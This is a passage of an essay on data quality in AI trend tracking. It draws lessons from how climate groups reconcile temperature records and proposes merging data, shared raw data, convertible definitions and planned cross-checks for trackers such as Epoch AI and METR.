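The groups' global temperature trends since 1979 differ by about 12% from lowest to highest, and those since 1951 by about 25%. The groups use much the same readings from weather stations and ships, and make similar corrections. Temperatures in neighbouring places also rise and fall together, so about 100 well-spaced points are enough for a good monthly average of the whole planet. Groups that choose different stations therefore still get nearly the same answer.

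Jones takes the independence of four organisations' corrections to their temperature data as evidence that the result is accurate. It is good evidence that none of them has made a gross processing error, but weaker evidence that the thermometers are accurate, because the organisations share them. Shared data is a bigger problem for AI trackers, because random errors at thousands of stations cancel out, while an error in the price of one Nvidia generation affects a large share of the world's chips.

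### Merging and sharing raw data

Trackers can coordinate by merging their datasets. Epoch AI's dataset, for example, includes data from Median Group and another GPU dataset. Merging suits facts with one right answer that anyone can look up, such as a chip's rated speed. It saves the most work and reveals duplicates and contradictions.

Merging works much less well for estimates, because afterwards no separate group is left to disagree. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists work more closely together, they become more certain while their findings become less likely to replicate. A merged database can reduce this problem by keeping each source's original figure in its own column, so that disagreements stay visible.

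Groups can also share raw data and analyse them separately, as the temperature groups have largely done. This costs little and isolates the effect of each group's choices. Thorne and colleagues list the conditions under which those choices matter most, including poorly documented changes in procedure and few instruments with little overlap. The satellite record met these conditions, and the trends that the three groups calculated from it differed by about as much as the size of the trends themselves. The network of surface stations is dense and stable, and the groups' trends from it nearly agree.

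By this test, Google's chip numbers are worth a separate analysis and Nvidia's rated speeds are not.

A single group can get some of the benefit of a second measurement by publishing its results under different assumptions. HadCRUT4 comes in 100 equally plausible versions, each with different values for the uncertain corrections. NOAA's trend is also available without its corrections, which lower the warming from 1901 to 2014 by about a fifth. Epoch AI could publish its chip counts in the same way. This is cheaper than a second group but covers only the choices the first group thought of.

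### Agreeing definitions

The temperature groups never agreed on a base period, the years whose average counts as zero. This does little harm, because changing the base period adds the same constant to every year and doesn't affect the trend. Anyone can convert one record to another's base. Jones's comparison and the reports of the UN's climate panel include a table of all the records over the same years.

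Some tracker definitions are just as easy to convert. METR combines several people's times on a task with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. Kwa notes that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. If that raised every time horizon by a quarter, a group using the ordinary average would seem to be about six weeks ahead of METR at the current doubling rate, but would find the same doubling time. One line in each group's documentation saying which average it uses would be enough to convert between them.

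Other definitions, such as FP32 performance and total processing performance, can't be converted into each other without the underlying chip data. A common definition would prevent some confusion, but it could also keep trackers using a poor measure. If all trackers had committed to peak FLOP/s, it would have been harder for Epoch AI to introduce its index, which also counts memory and the links between chips. It would be safer for each group to publish one common series alongside its preferred series.

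### Planned cross-checks

In a planned cross-check, groups stay separate but agree in advance to measure a few of the same things. Thorne and colleagues proposed doing this for the upper air, with perhaps 50 sites around the world that would each carry several kinds of instrument and serve as a reference for the wider networks. The sites would be expensive, but they would cost much less than the satellites whose readings they would check.

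Such a check found that three established records of ocean temperature were too cool. Drifting buoys read 0.1 to 0.2°C colder than ships, so as buoys spread they added a false cooling to any record that mixed the two. *NOAA was right* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2017) tested the established records against separate ones built from buoys alone, satellites alone and automatic floats alone. The old NOAA record was clearly too cool, and the British and Japanese ones were too cool by less. Comparing the established records with one another could not have shown that all three erred in the same direction, because they all drew on mixed data.

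To check a database of AI models, a second group could estimate the training compute of 50 randomly chosen models, under 2% of Epoch AI's list, without looking at the existing figures. If it found no serious errors in the 50, the rate of serious errors in the whole list would very probably be below 6%. The group should add the largest recent models to the sample, because the trend depends most on them and the evidence for them is weakest.

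Companies that publish rental indexes could cross-check them in two steps. On an agreed day, each company would apply its own formula first to a shared pool of quotes and then to its own data. Any gap between the results in the first step would come from the formulas, and any additional gap in the second would come from the choice of providers. Each company would have to share only its two results with the others, not its private deals.
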